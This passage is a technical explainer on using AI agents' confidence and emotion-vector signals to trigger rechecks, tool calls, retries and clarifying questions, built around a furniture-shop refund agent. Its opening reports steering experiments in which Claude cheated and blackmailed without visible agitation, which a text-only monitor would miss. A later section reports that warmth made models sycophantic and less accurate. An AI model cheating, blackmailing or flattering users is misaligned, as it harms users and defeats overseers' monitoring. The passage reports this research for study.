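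When steering toward "desperate" made Claude cheat, its writing showed no clear sign of desperation. When steering away from "calm" made it cheat, it wrote things like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT." This difference is the most important result for a tone monitor, because a classifier that read only the text would have detected the agitation in the second case but missed the first.

These experiments set the emotion artificially, so they show that it can change behavior but not how often it does so in normal use. There is less evidence from unsteered runs. Across six versions of the blackmail scenario, those with higher "desperate" readings tended to produce more blackmail. Nobody has shown that any emotion reading predicts a wrong answer in something as ordinary as a refusal about a sofa.

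Readings are also hard to compare between models. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models with similar strength, and all of them responded in the expected direction. But the readings changed by less than 20 in one model and more than 7,000 in another, mostly because activations are distributed differently in each model. A cutoff chosen for one model would therefore not work for another.

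Sofroniew and colleagues found that emotion vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words, so a "calm" reading doesn't mean that the agent is in a calm mood. The same vectors also respond to the emotions of the user and of fictional characters. The researchers looked for a signal of a lasting emotional state and found none that held up on ordinary text, although their methods could have missed one. They also state that the results don't show that the model feels anything. The monitor should therefore record "calm vector above average" rather than "the agent was calm".

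### Warmth and accuracy

Many companies want a loving tone, but in one steering experiment, strengthening the "loving" vector made Claude more sycophantic, and weakening it made Claude harsher. When a user said that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence. With the "loving" vector added, it called the paintings a gift.

In a study first released in 2025, Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Oxford tested whether training a model to be warm has a similar downside. They instructed GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style without changing the meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and compared each with its original version on questions with clear answers.

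| Questions | Increase in errors (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the average increase was 7.4 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness and 11 points when the user stated a false belief. (The paper's abstract gives 10 to 30 points, which presumably refers to the worst combinations of model and question.)

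Training in itself doesn't seem to cause the extra errors. Three models trained on cold, concise versions of the same replies had error rates ranging from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals. The warm models did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model did worse on one of them. Their replies were shorter, but their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after adjusting for length. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warmth and honesty often conflict in human conversation and that models learn this from text, but they did not test this explanation.

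Most businesses would set an agent's tone through instructions rather than training. When Ibrahim and colleagues told three of the original models to be warmer, the loss of accuracy was smaller and less consistent than with training, but it still reached 14 points for one model and 12 for another when the user stated a false belief.

The study compares warm models with less warm ones. A single model's warmer replies may be no less accurate than its cooler ones, so the finding is no reason to distrust a draft for being warm. But if the shop tells the agent to be friendlier, it should run the agent again on old cases, including some in which an upset customer is sure of something untrue. Those cases may reveal a different mistake from the wrongful refusal. For example, a customer who bought a sofa at the normal price five weeks ago might write that she is having a terrible month and is sure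 she has 60 days, and a warmer agent would be more likely to agree.

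## When a signal should trigger a recheck or a tool call

A recorded confidence of 55% helps the sofa customer only if the shop has a rule for acting on it. Rechecking every draft would take time and money, leave many errors in place and occasionally turn a right answer into a wrong one. So the shop needs to know how low the confidence in a draft has to be before a recheck is worth doing.

### The break-even confidence

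Let $p$ be the chance that a draft is right, $L$ the cost of sending a wrong one and $c$ the cost of a recheck. The recheck fixes a share $r$ of the wrong drafts and spoils a share $b$ of the right ones. Without a recheck, the expected loss is $(1-p)L$. With one, the shop pays for the recheck, for the errors it misses and for the errors it adds:

$$c + (1-r)(1-p)L + bpL$$

The recheck pays if this is less than $(1-p)L$, which simplifies to

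$$r(1-p)L - bpL > c$$

Solving for $p$ gives the boundary below which the shop should recheck:

$$p^* = \frac{r - c/L}{r + b}$$

Suppose a wrong refusal costs the shop \$100, and a recheck costs \$5, fixes half of errors and makes 2% of right answers wrong. A recheck then saves money on average when confidence is below 0.45 / 0.52, or about 0.87. At 55% confidence, rechecking the sofa refusal prevents \$22.50 of expected loss, adds \$1.10 of expected loss from new errors and costs \$5, so it saves \$16.40 on average.

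Overconfidence makes the rule fail. If the model states 90% for a group of replies, the shop expects a recheck to save \$3.20 and skips it. If only 70% of those replies are right, the recheck would have saved \$13.60, so skipping it loses \$8.60 per reply. The opposite mistake, stating 70% when the truth is 90%, wastes only \$1.80. In general, a rating on the wrong side of the boundary costs

$$(r + b)\,L\,|p - p^*|$$

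where $p$ is the true chance. In this example that is 52 cents for every percentage point between the true chance and the boundary. A rating on the right side costs nothing, however inaccurate it is. A model that states 80% when the truth is 50% still triggers the recheck. But since most ratings cluster near the top of the scale, a shop that used the raw numbers would hardly ever recheck, so it should first correct them using past cases.

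The same rule applies to tool calls, with different values. If looking up the order costs \$1, fixes 80% of errors and spoils 1% of right answers, the boundary is 0.975, and the agent should look up nearly every order. The harness can apply the rule in a line of code. The model may also be able to weigh these factors itself, since *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) found that models could balance uncertainty against the cost of acting when the prompt gave them explicit prior probabilities.

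### How many errors a recheck fixes and adds

The 50% and 2% in the example are guesses. To measure the real rates, the shop has to score the same drafts before and after the recheck, because a change in overall accuracy doesn't show how many answers the recheck fixed and how many it spoiled. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) scored two small open models, Llama 3.2 and Mistral, this way on 500 arithmetic problems. Each model solved the problems alone and then again after reading the other's worked solutions. Mistral's accuracy rose from 35% to 85%, while Llama's fell from 84% to 67% because it fixed 32 wrong answers but spoiled 114 right ones.

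*Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) gives rates for models that check and correct their own reasoning without outside help. The last column below shows where the boundary would be for the furniture shop, with $L = 100$ and $c = 5$.

| Recheck | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed in the example | 50% | 2% | 0.87 |
| Mistral reads Llama's solution | 80% | 6% | 0.87 |
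| Llama reads Mistral's solution | 40% | 27% | 0.52 |
| Models check their own reasoning | 10.8% | 3.9% | 0.39 |

With the rates in the last row, the shop should not recheck the sofa refusal even at 55%, because the recheck would do more harm than good. The models in that study flagged about three-quarters of the wrong answers they checked, so their main weakness was correcting errors.

The more accurate an agent already is, the better a recheck has to be. At 75% accuracy there are three right answers for every wrong one, so even ignoring the time and compute it takes, a recheck helps only if the share of errors it fixes is more than three times the share of right answers it spoils. At 95% accuracy it must be more than 19 times as large. Reitich cites a test in which GPT-4 reviewed its own answers to 200 grade-school math problems and its score fell from 191 to 183. It had nine errors to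 fix, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 right answers.

Stronger models don't necessarily fix a larger share of their errors. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026), GPT-3.5 and a Claude model corrected 1.6 to 1.7 times as large a share of their errors as a stronger DeepSeek model did. The paper suggests that stronger models make deeper errors, which are harder to undo. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its errors and the Claude model only 10%, yet they corrected similar shares, so how often a model detects its errors poorly predicts how often a second try fixes them.

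How the agent rechecks an answer also affects the result. According to *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025), models keep more of their right answers when they receive outside feedback than when they rely on their own judgment. For the sofa, looking up the order date or asking the customer for it is therefore likely to work better than telling the model to think again. If the model has to review its own text, the shop could present the draft as a colleague's. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier research in which models corrected errors attributed to a user or a tool but missed the same errors in their own output. Structured instructions may also help. In *Think²*, Elenjical, Kavuri and Varma (2026) told two small models to plan, monitor and evaluate their work, which tripled the number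 of successful self-corrections. This improves accuracy overall only if the number of right answers changed to wrong ones rises by less than the number of successful corrections.

Adding material to a recheck prompt can also do harm. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 when given only the task and the program, and 100 when also given material written by Mistral. A team that adds a second model's notes to its recheck prompt should therefore measure again how often rechecks break correct work.

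The shop also shouldn't repeat a recheck indefinitely. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) found diminishing returns from longer chains of corrections, probably because the easy errors get fixed first. Agents also fix some errors without help. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes an agent booking a flight that typed "SEA" into the browser's address bar instead of the departure field. It noticed one step later and was back on track three steps after that. Help at the moment of the mistake would have saved only a few steps. During a run, $r$ should therefore count only the errors that the agent wouldn't have fixed by itself.

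### Searching when a word is improbable

In 2023, search triggers were among the first uses of a model's confidence to control what it does next. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Active Retrieval Augmented Generation*, proposed a method called FLARE for long answers, where one search at the start may not cover everything the model goes on to write. FLARE works sentence by sentence:

1. The model drafts the next sentence without new search results.
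2. If every token has a probability above a threshold, the sentence stays.
3. Otherwise, the software turns the sentence into a search query. It removes the improbable words or has a model write a question about them, so that a wrong guess doesn't mislead the search.
4. The model rewrites the sentence with the documents found.

If the shop's agent drafted "Our return period is 30 days" and "30" had a probability of 0.40, FLARE would remove the number and use the rest of the sentence as a search query. The table shows how often GPT-3.5 correctly answered questions that combine two facts from Wikipedia and yes/no questions that need general knowledge.

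| Search | Two-fact questions | Yes/no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 72.9% |
| Once, at the start | 39.4% | 68.6% |
| After every sentence, using the previous sentence | 39.0% | 71.0% |
| FLARE | 51.0% | 77.3% |

On the two-fact questions, the trigger probably contributed little to the gain. Accuracy was already 48.8% when the software searched at every sentence but used the upcoming sentence as the query instead of the previous one. The trigger mainly reduced the number of searches, since accuracy stopped rising once about 60% of sentences led to one. The trigger mattered more on the yes/no questions. Searching once at the start gave worse answers than not searching, and FLARE's accuracy fell when more than half of the sentences led to a search. An irrelevant document can make a right answer wrong, so $b$ isn't zero for searches either.

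Jiang and colleagues found no significant gain from FLARE on two other datasets, one of short dialogue replies and one of open-ended questions. FLARE also has the weaknesses of token probabilities. It can start a pointless search when a probability is low only because several wordings would fit, and it won't start one when a wrong return period has a probability of 0.98.

### Deciding whether a tool is needed

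An agent can also decide before it starts whether it needs a tool. The simplest way is to ask the model, but small models often answer badly. *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces a check on the model's answer, called MeCo. The model answers "Yes" or "No" with a brief explanation, and a probe then reads the model's activations at the "Yes" or "No".

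The researchers found the probe's direction much as others find persona vectors, by comparing activations under opposite instructions, one calling for good self-assessment and the other for poor. Correct "Yes" answers tended to score higher on this direction than incorrect ones, and correct "No" answers lower than incorrect ones. A "Yes" with a low score or a "No" with a high score is therefore probably wrong, so MeCo needs two thresholds.

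On a benchmark of 1,040 requests, Llama 3 8B's answers about whether it needed a tool were right 58.3% of the time. A threshold on the probability of "Yes" raised this to 62.7%, and MeCo, which uses the model's activations, raised it to 74.0%. But when the prompt explained why a model might need tools and gave five examples, MeCo added only about 3 points, and after fine-tuning on 4,000 examples it added 1.5 points. On questions about whether to search for information, the threshold alone raised accuracy from 63% to 75%, and MeCo reached 76%. The activations seem to help most when the model has had little guidance on when to use tools.

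These figures measure the decision, not the final answer, and Li and colleagues leave tests of complete tasks to future work. The search questions were also easy to sort, because those that needed a search came from recent news and the rest were about common facts, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun. A probe could do well by recognizing news, without detecting whether the model could answer the question. A better test would check whether each model can answer each question without searching, and count a search as necessary only if it can't.

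*Look Before You Leap* uses activations in a similar way to decide when an agent should consult external memory. The system rejected 87.6% of deliberately misleading memories and used 38.4% fewer extra tokens, with no loss of reasoning accuracy. For the furniture shop, ordinary code may be enough, because every question about a return requires looking up the customer's purchase date, which the model can't know.

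### Trying again when a web search ends in doubt

Some questions require dozens of searches, and an early mistake can ruin the whole attempt. *BrowseConf* (Ou, Li and colleagues, 2025) has web agents state their confidence from 0 to 100 with the final answer and start over if it is below a threshold. If ten attempts all fall below the threshold, the agent returns the answer it was most confident in.

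The threshold was the lowest rating above which answers to a separate group of questions were more accurate than average by a fixed percentage. This avoids taking the ratings literally, which would have been a mistake because DeepSeek-V3.1 was right only 53% of the time when it gave a rating between 90 and 94, and the other model, gpt-oss-120b, did worse. But almost no answers rated below 70 were right, so the ratings could still be used to decide which attempts to abandon.

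| Method | gpt-oss-120b, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, English | DeepSeek-V3.1, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 33.8% | 29.5% | 51.1% |
| Majority of ten attempts | 47.5% | 36.7% | 59.9% |
| Retry from scratch | 52.1% (3.8 attempts) | 41.3% (5.7) | 59.2% (3.4) |
| Retry, ruling out earlier answers | 54.5% (3.9) | 41.8% (5.7) | 54.3% (3.7) |

Retrying from scratch matched or beat a vote among ten attempts while using about a third to just over half as many. A fairer comparison would include a vote among four or six attempts, which might have done nearly as well as the vote among ten. Telling the agent to avoid its earlier answers helped slightly on the English questions but lowered DeepSeek's score by about 5 points on the Chinese ones. The instruction does harm whenever an early answer was right but had a low rating, because it makes the agent give a different answer.

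### A fast monitor that calls a slow one

Retrying at the end can't recover the searches already wasted, so it makes sense to check for problems at every step. But having a second model critique every step is slow. In *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring Inspired by Cognitive Neuroscience*, Sun, Wang and colleagues therefore use a calculation that takes little compute to decide when to call the critic.

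The calculation compares two kinds of uncertainty. Search entropy is the spread of meanings among the five documents found. Reasoning entropy is the average spread of the token probabilities while the model reasons about them. When documents conflict, a model should be less sure. The researchers fit a straight line to steps from successful runs to predict how much reasoning entropy goes with a given search entropy:

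$$\widehat{RE} = \alpha \cdot SE + \beta$$

A step counts as abnormal if its reasoning entropy is more than two standard deviations from the line. This catches agents that are unsure when the evidence is clear or sure when it conflicts.

Suppose the shop's search finds three notes giving a 30-day return period and two giving 60 days. If the software puts them into two groups, the search entropy is 0.67 nats. If the expected reasoning entropy is $0.5 \cdot SE + 0.2$, it comes to about 0.54. An actual value of 0.10, with a standard deviation of 0.15, is nearly three standard deviations below that, so the agent counts as suspiciously confident, which triggers the critic. But the software groups documents by overall meaning, and return policies that differ only in a number might well end up in the same group. The search entropy would then be 0, and the agent's confidence would look normal.

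The critic receives the current step along with two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures. If it finds an error, it adds a suggestion to the agent's context. This table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks of difficult searches.

| Agent | Alone | Critic at every step | Fast and slow monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tongyi-DeepResearch | 57.0% | 58.6% | 63.2% |
| MiroThinker | 44.5% | 45.2% | 49.3% |
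| Qwen3-30B | 27.2% | 34.8% | 41.1% |

For the two agents that Sun and colleagues timed, the monitors increased running time by 3% to 7%, while a critic at every step increased it by 12% to 22%.

Most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the examples of past runs. On 100 questions from one benchmark, Tongyi-DeepResearch got 51% right alone and 62% with both monitors. Without the past runs it got 53%, slightly below the 55% it got with a critic called at every step. With the past runs but a trigger based only on reasoning entropy, it got 57%. The trigger's clearest benefit is therefore saving time. The study didn't test calling the critic at random steps, which would have shown how much the timing contributes to accuracy.

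Finding the exact mistake remains difficult. On two collections of failed runs by groups of agents, GPT-5 identified the faulty step in 14% and 19% of cases. Adding examples from past runs raised these rates to 51% and 29%.

### The metacognitive harness

The most detailed test of confidence as a trigger comes from Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*. They asked nine models for pre-answer and post-answer confidence. Higher ratings generally went with more right answers, but the models didn't consistently reason longer about problems that they rated as doubtful. The researchers therefore built a harness that makes this decision for the model:

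1. The model rates its chance of solving the problem from 0 to 1 and gives a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. The model solves the problem, rates its answer and gives a reason for that rating.
3. A small classifier turns the two ratings into a probability that the answer is right. If the probability is high enough (0.7 in the version used for detailed tests), the harness stops.
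4. Otherwise the model tries again, with up to four attempts in all. It sees its earlier answers, the ratings and the reasons for them, but not its earlier reasoning, and the prompt tells it to try a different method.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call to a model compares their reasoning, in random order and without the ratings. It has to choose one of the existing answers and can't write a new one.

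In one example, the model had to name the present-day Vietnamese province where a Ming general suffered his first major defeat. Its confidence was 0.30 before answering and 0.18 afterward. Its four attempts named four different provinces, so there was no majority answer, but the final comparison picked the right one. On an easy programming problem, the model's confidence was also 0.30 before answering. It rose to 0.99 afterward because the model had checked its program against the examples, and the harness stopped after one attempt.

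#### Which models pass the diagnosis

The classifier is a support vector machine that uses the two ratings to separate right answers from wrong ones, with a boundary that may be curved. Cao and colleagues fitted one for each model on the same 100 problems, which they also used to test whether the model's ratings were good enough for the harness. The pre-answer rating, the post-answer rating and the combined probability each needed an AUROC of at least 0.60 and an ECE of at most 0.15. Of the nine models, only Claude Sonnet 4.6 met all six requirements.

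| Model | AUROC, post-answer | ECE, post-answer | AUROC, combined | ECE, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.09 |
| GPT-OSS | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.84 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.66 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.04 |

The tests may be too strict because they require the raw ratings to be well calibrated before the classifier corrects them. GPT-OSS failed on its raw ratings, but it ranked its answers better than Sonnet did, and its combined probability was well calibrated. That should be enough for a rule with a fitted boundary. However, the combined figures probably overstate performance somewhat, because the researchers tried 134 versions of the classifier for each model and kept the one with the best AUROC on only 100 problems.

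#### Results on the full benchmarks

The harness raised Sonnet's accuracy on 1,859 problems from 48.3% to 56.9%, with 2.4 attempts per problem on average.

| Method | Right answers | Attempts | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 48.3% | 1.0 | \$0.29 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4% | 1.5 | \$0.45 |
| Four attempts, then a model writes the final answer | 53.7% | 4.0 | \$1.42 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9% | 2.4 | \$0.78 |

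Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 60.0% on expert-level science questions, from 74.3% to 84.3% on programming and from 36.1% to 41.1% on problems with images. (All six accuracies reported for the science questions are whole percentages. That would be an odd coincidence with 668 questions, so this part of the result may rest on a smaller sample.)

At least one of the harness's attempts was right for 62.2% of the problems, slightly more than the 60.5% for four independent attempts, even though the harness made fewer attempts. This suggests that it uses its attempts efficiently. But the harness differs from the other methods in its trigger, the feedback it gives to each retry and how it chooses the final answer, and the comparison doesn't show which of these differences helped.

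The gains depended on the model's confidence in its first answer. Accuracy rose from 16% to 42% where confidence was low and from 36% to 55% where it was medium. Any method of retrying would gain more where there are more errors to fix, but the harness fixed a similar share of errors in both groups, about 30% after subtracting the right answers it spoiled. Where confidence was high, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. The harness made fewer retries in this group, but its retries spoiled more answers than they fixed.

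This result suggests that $r$ and $b$ vary between answers, although the recheck rule assumes they are constant. A third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, so with $r = 0.5$ and $b = 0.02$, retries should have helped there too. These may be errors that the model repeats on every attempt. If so, retrying with the same model would waste money, but checking the order record could still help.

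#### The test on 100 problems

Cao and colleagues changed one part of the harness at a time to find out which parts matter, and ran each version on 100 problems from the benchmarks. Sonnet solved 44% of these on its first attempt.

| Version | Right answers | 95% interval | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full harness | 47.0% | 37 to 57 | 2.6 |
| Random retries, same number of attempts | 45.7% | 43 to 48 | 2.6 |
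| Without the pre-answer rating | 45.0% | 35 to 55 | 2.8 |
| Without the post-answer rating | 42.0% | 33 to 52 | 3.1 |
| Most confident of four attempts | 44.0% | 35 to 54 | 4.0 |
| Retries see the full earlier reasoning | 40.0% | 31 to 50 | 3.1 |

The comparison with random retries doesn't support Cao and colleagues' conclusion that the gain comes from more than extra attempts. The full harness solved about one more problem than random retries, and the interval for its accuracy includes every other result in the table. With four attempts, Sonnet found a right answer to only 53 of the 100 problems, so even a perfect trigger and perfect selection could have added just 9 points. The confidence signals may have caused much of the gain on the full benchmarks, but this test can't show that they did. Running random retries on all 1,859 problems would be much more informative.

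The ratings helped the harness identify answers that needed no more work. When the full harness stopped after one attempt, the answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% when the decision to stop was random. Accuracy apparently rose little because the harness spent the attempts it saved on problems that Sonnet mostly couldn't solve.

The model did worst when the retry prompt included its full earlier reasoning, getting fewer answers right than if it had never retried. It probably follows its earlier argument into the same mistake. The difference of 7 problems from the full harness could be chance, but a recheck prompt with only the draft and the reason for doubt is also shorter and cheaper, so the shop loses little by using it.

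Choosing the most confident of four attempts was no better than taking the first. Sonnet's ratings varied much more between problems (standard deviation 0.27) than between attempts at the same problem (typically 0.05). But in the web searches studied by Ou and colleagues, weighting votes by confidence raised gpt-oss-120b's accuracy on the English questions from 47.5% to 52.2%. A web agent sometimes finds a page that confirms its answer, which may give it a better reason to prefer one attempt over another.

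Cao and colleagues tested only benchmark problems, not agents that use tools over many steps. The furniture shop would need its own comparison, which would take little extra work. Besides the drafts its rule selects, the shop could recheck a random 5% of the others and have staff judge each rechecked draft before and after the recheck. This would show how many errors rechecking fixes and how many right answers it spoils at each level of confidence, including among confident refusals, which the rule never selects.

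## Giving the record back to the agent

The harness can use a rating of 55% to hold back the sofa refusal without showing the model the number. It compares the rating with a threshold, looks up the order and calls the model again. Engineers might also read the rating in a log weeks later, when they check which drafts were wrong. The record directly affects the model's next output only if the harness copies it into the context.

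A system can leave out that last use. *Critic Experience Bank* (2026) describes a critic, a second model that rates each action before the agent carries it out. After each run, another model labels every step as productive or unproductive. These labels go to the critic rather than the agent, and the critic draws on them when it rates later actions.

Copying the record into the context affects the agent's next action because a model's output depends on all the text before it. If $h$ is the history and $e$ is a recorded doubt, the next action comes from $P(a \mid h, e)$ instead of $P(a \mid h)$. Suppose the shop's agent has read both notes and plans to refuse, so the most likely next text is a refusal. Adding the sentence "I don't know whether she bought the sofa in the holiday sale" to the context makes a question about the purchase more likely. The model's weights stay the same, and the effect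 ends when the harness removes the sentence. A mistaken doubt can influence the model in the same way as a justified one.

### Agentic Uncertainty Quantification

Zhang and colleagues built a method around this effect in January 2026 and called it Agentic Uncertainty Quantification (AUQ). An ordinary agent's history contains its observations $o_i$ and actions $a_i$. With AUQ it also contains a confidence rating $c_i$ and an explanation $e_i$ for each step:

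$$M_t = \{(o_i, a_i, c_i, e_i)\}_{i=0}^{t-1}$$

The prompt tells the model to explain what makes it confident, what doubts it has, which information might be missing and which other actions it considered. The idea is that written doubts will steer later steps away from firm commitments and toward gathering information. If the rating is low, the harness also intervenes before the action runs:

1. It compares the rating with a threshold $\tau$, 0.85 by default. If the rating is at least that high, the action runs.
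2. Otherwise the model receives its own proposal, rating and stated concerns, and has to write a new response that addresses those concerns.
3. The harness samples three revisions this way. Each can go through up to three rounds.
4. A vote weighted by confidence picks the action.
5. If the agent has been working with only its last five steps and the winning score is still below the threshold, the harness loads the full history and repeats the reflection once.
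6. The chosen action runs, and its new rating and explanation go into the history.

The score of an action $a$ in the vote is

$$S(a) = \frac{1}{3} \sum_{k=1}^{3} c_k\, \mathbb{1}(a_k = a)$$

Suppose two revisions for the sofa case ask about the purchase, with ratings of 0.80 and 0.70, and one refuses the return with 0.95. Asking scores 0.50 and refusing 0.32, so asking wins even though refusing has the highest single rating. Two matching revisions out of three can score at most 0.67, so with a threshold of 0.85, any disagreement makes an agent with a short history load the full history. That may be reasonable, since disagreement is a warning sign, but it makes the threshold much stricter for the vote than for a single rating.

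#### The bowl and the desk lamp

In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a bowl under a desk lamp. The bowl was on a desk and the lamp was on a dresser elsewhere in the room. A plain agent kept examining the bowl and putting it back. It picked up the bowl six times before reaching the 50-step limit, and its stated confidence never fell below 0.65.

The agent with AUQ also started badly. Its first two reflections only swapped the order of looking around and examining the desk. At the fourth step it proposed to look around again, with a confidence of 0.80, and explained that the lamp was missing and that another look was unlikely to help. It then generated three revised actions, which were to examine the desk again, go to a side table or go to a shelf. The agent chose the shelf, with a new confidence of 0.85. It then found the lamp on the dresser, went back for the bowl and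 finished after ten actions. A rating of 0.80 alone would also have triggered the reflection, but the agent would not have had the note about the missing lamp to use in it.

#### Success and calibration

Zhang and colleagues ran 140 tasks in ALFWorld, a household simulator, and 140 in WebShop, a simulated online shop. The calibration figures in the table use the confidence at the last step of each ALFWorld run.

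| Agent | ALFWorld success | WebShop success | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63.6% | 29.3% | 0.306 | 0.258 |
| Majority of six samples at each step | 69.5% | 37.1% | 0.185 | 0.224 |
| Record kept, no reflection | 65.7% | 31.4% | 0.109 | 0.220 |
| Reflection, record not kept | 72.9% | 38.6% | 0.205 | 0.202 |
| Full AUQ | 74.3% | 42.9% | 0.174 | 0.218 |

With the record but no reflection, the agent solved only three more tasks in each environment. When it already used reflection, adding the record helped it solve two more in ALFWorld and six more in WebShop. Most of the improvement in success came from reflection, but reflection also feeds the model's words back to it within a single step, and it is hard to say how much those words contribute. An agent that had to double-check every action solved 66.4% of tasks in ALFWorld and 33.4% in WebShop, but it didn't get three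 revisions to choose from.

Calibration improved much more than success. The record cut the ECE from 0.306 to 0.109 and raised the AUROC from 0.913 to 0.963. But the Brier score of 0.220 is hardly better than the 0.225 an agent would get by always stating its success rate of 66%. These scores can occur together if the ratings rank the runs almost correctly but lie very close together. For example, if every successful run had ended at 0.78 and every failed one at 0.74, the ECE would be 0.109 and the Brier score 0.220. A rule with a cutoff of 0.70 would accept all of these runs.

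The full method solved 20 of the 51 tasks that the plain agent had failed, but it also failed 5 of the 89 that the plain agent had solved. In the terms of the recheck rule, it fixed 39% of errors and spoiled 6% of successes. (Zhang and colleagues give 14.3% and 3.6%, but those are shares of all 140 tasks.) In one spoiled run, the agent had correctly identified a pen on a desk. A slightly low rating then triggered a reflection that raised the possibility that the pen was a pencil, and the agent went to a drawer and eventually ran out of steps.

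Reflection made each ALFWorld run about 1.4 times as expensive in tokens. Zhang and colleagues argue that the higher success rate still lowers the cost per solved task, but their main results imply the opposite:

$$1.4 \times \frac{63.6}{74.3} \approx 1.20$$

Each solved task costs about 20% more. Small changes in the threshold can also have a large effect on cost because the ratings cluster on a few numbers. In a separate test with the full history, raising the threshold from 0.85 to 0.90 increased the share of steps with reflection from 36% to 77% and doubled the number of model calls. The success rate rose from 87.9% to 92.1%.

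### The same prompt with and without the record

Matsnev separately tested the effect of keeping the record in context. Two versions of an agent received the same request for a confidence rating and an explanation at every step, but one discarded the rating and explanation after each step, while the other kept them in its history. The table shows the results on ALFWorld, with AUROC calculated from the last rating of each run.

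| Model | Success, discarded | Success, kept | AUROC, discarded | AUROC, kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 57.5% | 68.5% | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 72.9% | 70.8% | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| GLM-4.7 | 83.1% | 70.9% | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 45.1% | 38.9% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 44.4% | 33.3% | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Giving the record back improved both success and the ranking of runs for GPT-5.1, as the AUQ results would suggest, but worsened both for the other four models. Qwen's final rating went from a very good signal to almost none.

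Each figure comes from at most 100 runs, so a 10-point gap in success could be chance, as could the fall in the five-model average from 60.6% to 56.5%. On WebShop, GPT-5.1 again gained about 10 points and Qwen gained 3, while the other three models did worse. DeepSeek's fall from 23.0% to 8.1% is hard to attribute to chance. But on a set of simulated websites, GLM-4.7 rose from 0% to 22.4%. The benefit seems to depend on the model. Zhang and colleagues warn that models with fewer than about 7 billion parameters express uncertainty poorly, but that can't explain these losses, because four of Matsnev's five models are much larger and the fifth, GPT-5.1, was among the strongest of its time.

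The comparison also can't show why the record helps or harms the agent. Scrambled lessons worked about as well as real ones for some of the web agents described earlier, so the extra text alone might change how an agent behaves. A third version of the agent, given ratings and explanations copied from an unrelated run, would help separate the effect of the record's content from the effect of the extra text.

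### Doubts during long searches

AUQ assumes that a low rating in the middle of a run is a good reason to intervene. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five open models on difficult web searches and expert questions. At the end of a run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well, with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither confidence nor any signal based on token probabilities exceeded 0.60. Flagging every run with confidence below 90% at the halfway point would have caught 96% of the failures. But 64% of the flagged runs failed, compared with 62% of all runs, so the rule was barely better than flagging at random.

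The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction. In one set of questions, agents changed approach at least once in 87% of runs, with an average of 8.5 changes per run. One agent had to name a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, as it tried the clues separately and then together. The combined search led it to the right person, Francis Bartels, and its confidence rose to 95%. An intervention at 60% would have made the agent reconsider a search it was about to improve anyway.

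Li and colleagues then compared AUQ with the restarts of Ou and colleagues, which depend only on the final rating. With a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy for both models on all three sets of questions. This is consistent with the ALFWorld results, because an agent stuck in a loop there may never reach a final answer. Zhang and colleagues' research test used AUQ differently, to review the plan before any searching began. The quality score of the reports rose from 50.6 to 52.0 out of 100, with Gemini 2.5 Pro both writing and grading them.

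Early ratings were more useful on command-line coding tasks, with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.78 halfway through. Li and colleagues suggest this is because commands change files, so an early mistake constrains what the agent can do later, whereas an unhelpful search does no lasting damage. Similarly, if the shop agent has doubts about a search of its notes, it can search again, but it needs to resolve doubts about a refund before paying it.

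### Asking the user

Reflection can't supply a fact that only the customer knows. Matsnev has the model rate its doubt about the request separately from its confidence in the action, which is meant to reveal when such a fact is missing. The doubt rating is 0 if the request has exactly one correct interpretation, 0.5 if it leaves open something the user probably cares about, and 1 if it lacks critical details. The model gives this rating before choosing an action, and at 0.5 or above it has to ask for clarification. Both ratings and their explanations go back into the history.

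An agent that can report only one confidence score has two bad options when a request is incomplete. It can give a low rating, which looks the same as a low rating for a clear but difficult task, or it can pick an interpretation and give a high rating for carrying it out.

To test the method, Matsnev removed details from half the tasks in WebShop and ALFWorld. A request for a black leather item might lose both adjectives, and "put a mug on the desk" might become "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete request, it received the full version and carried on. The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of questions that were about incomplete requests) and recall (the share of incomplete requests that led to a question):

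$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

| Method, average of five models | F1, ALFWorld | F1, WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| One rating, discarded | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| One rating, kept | 0.50 | 0.21 |
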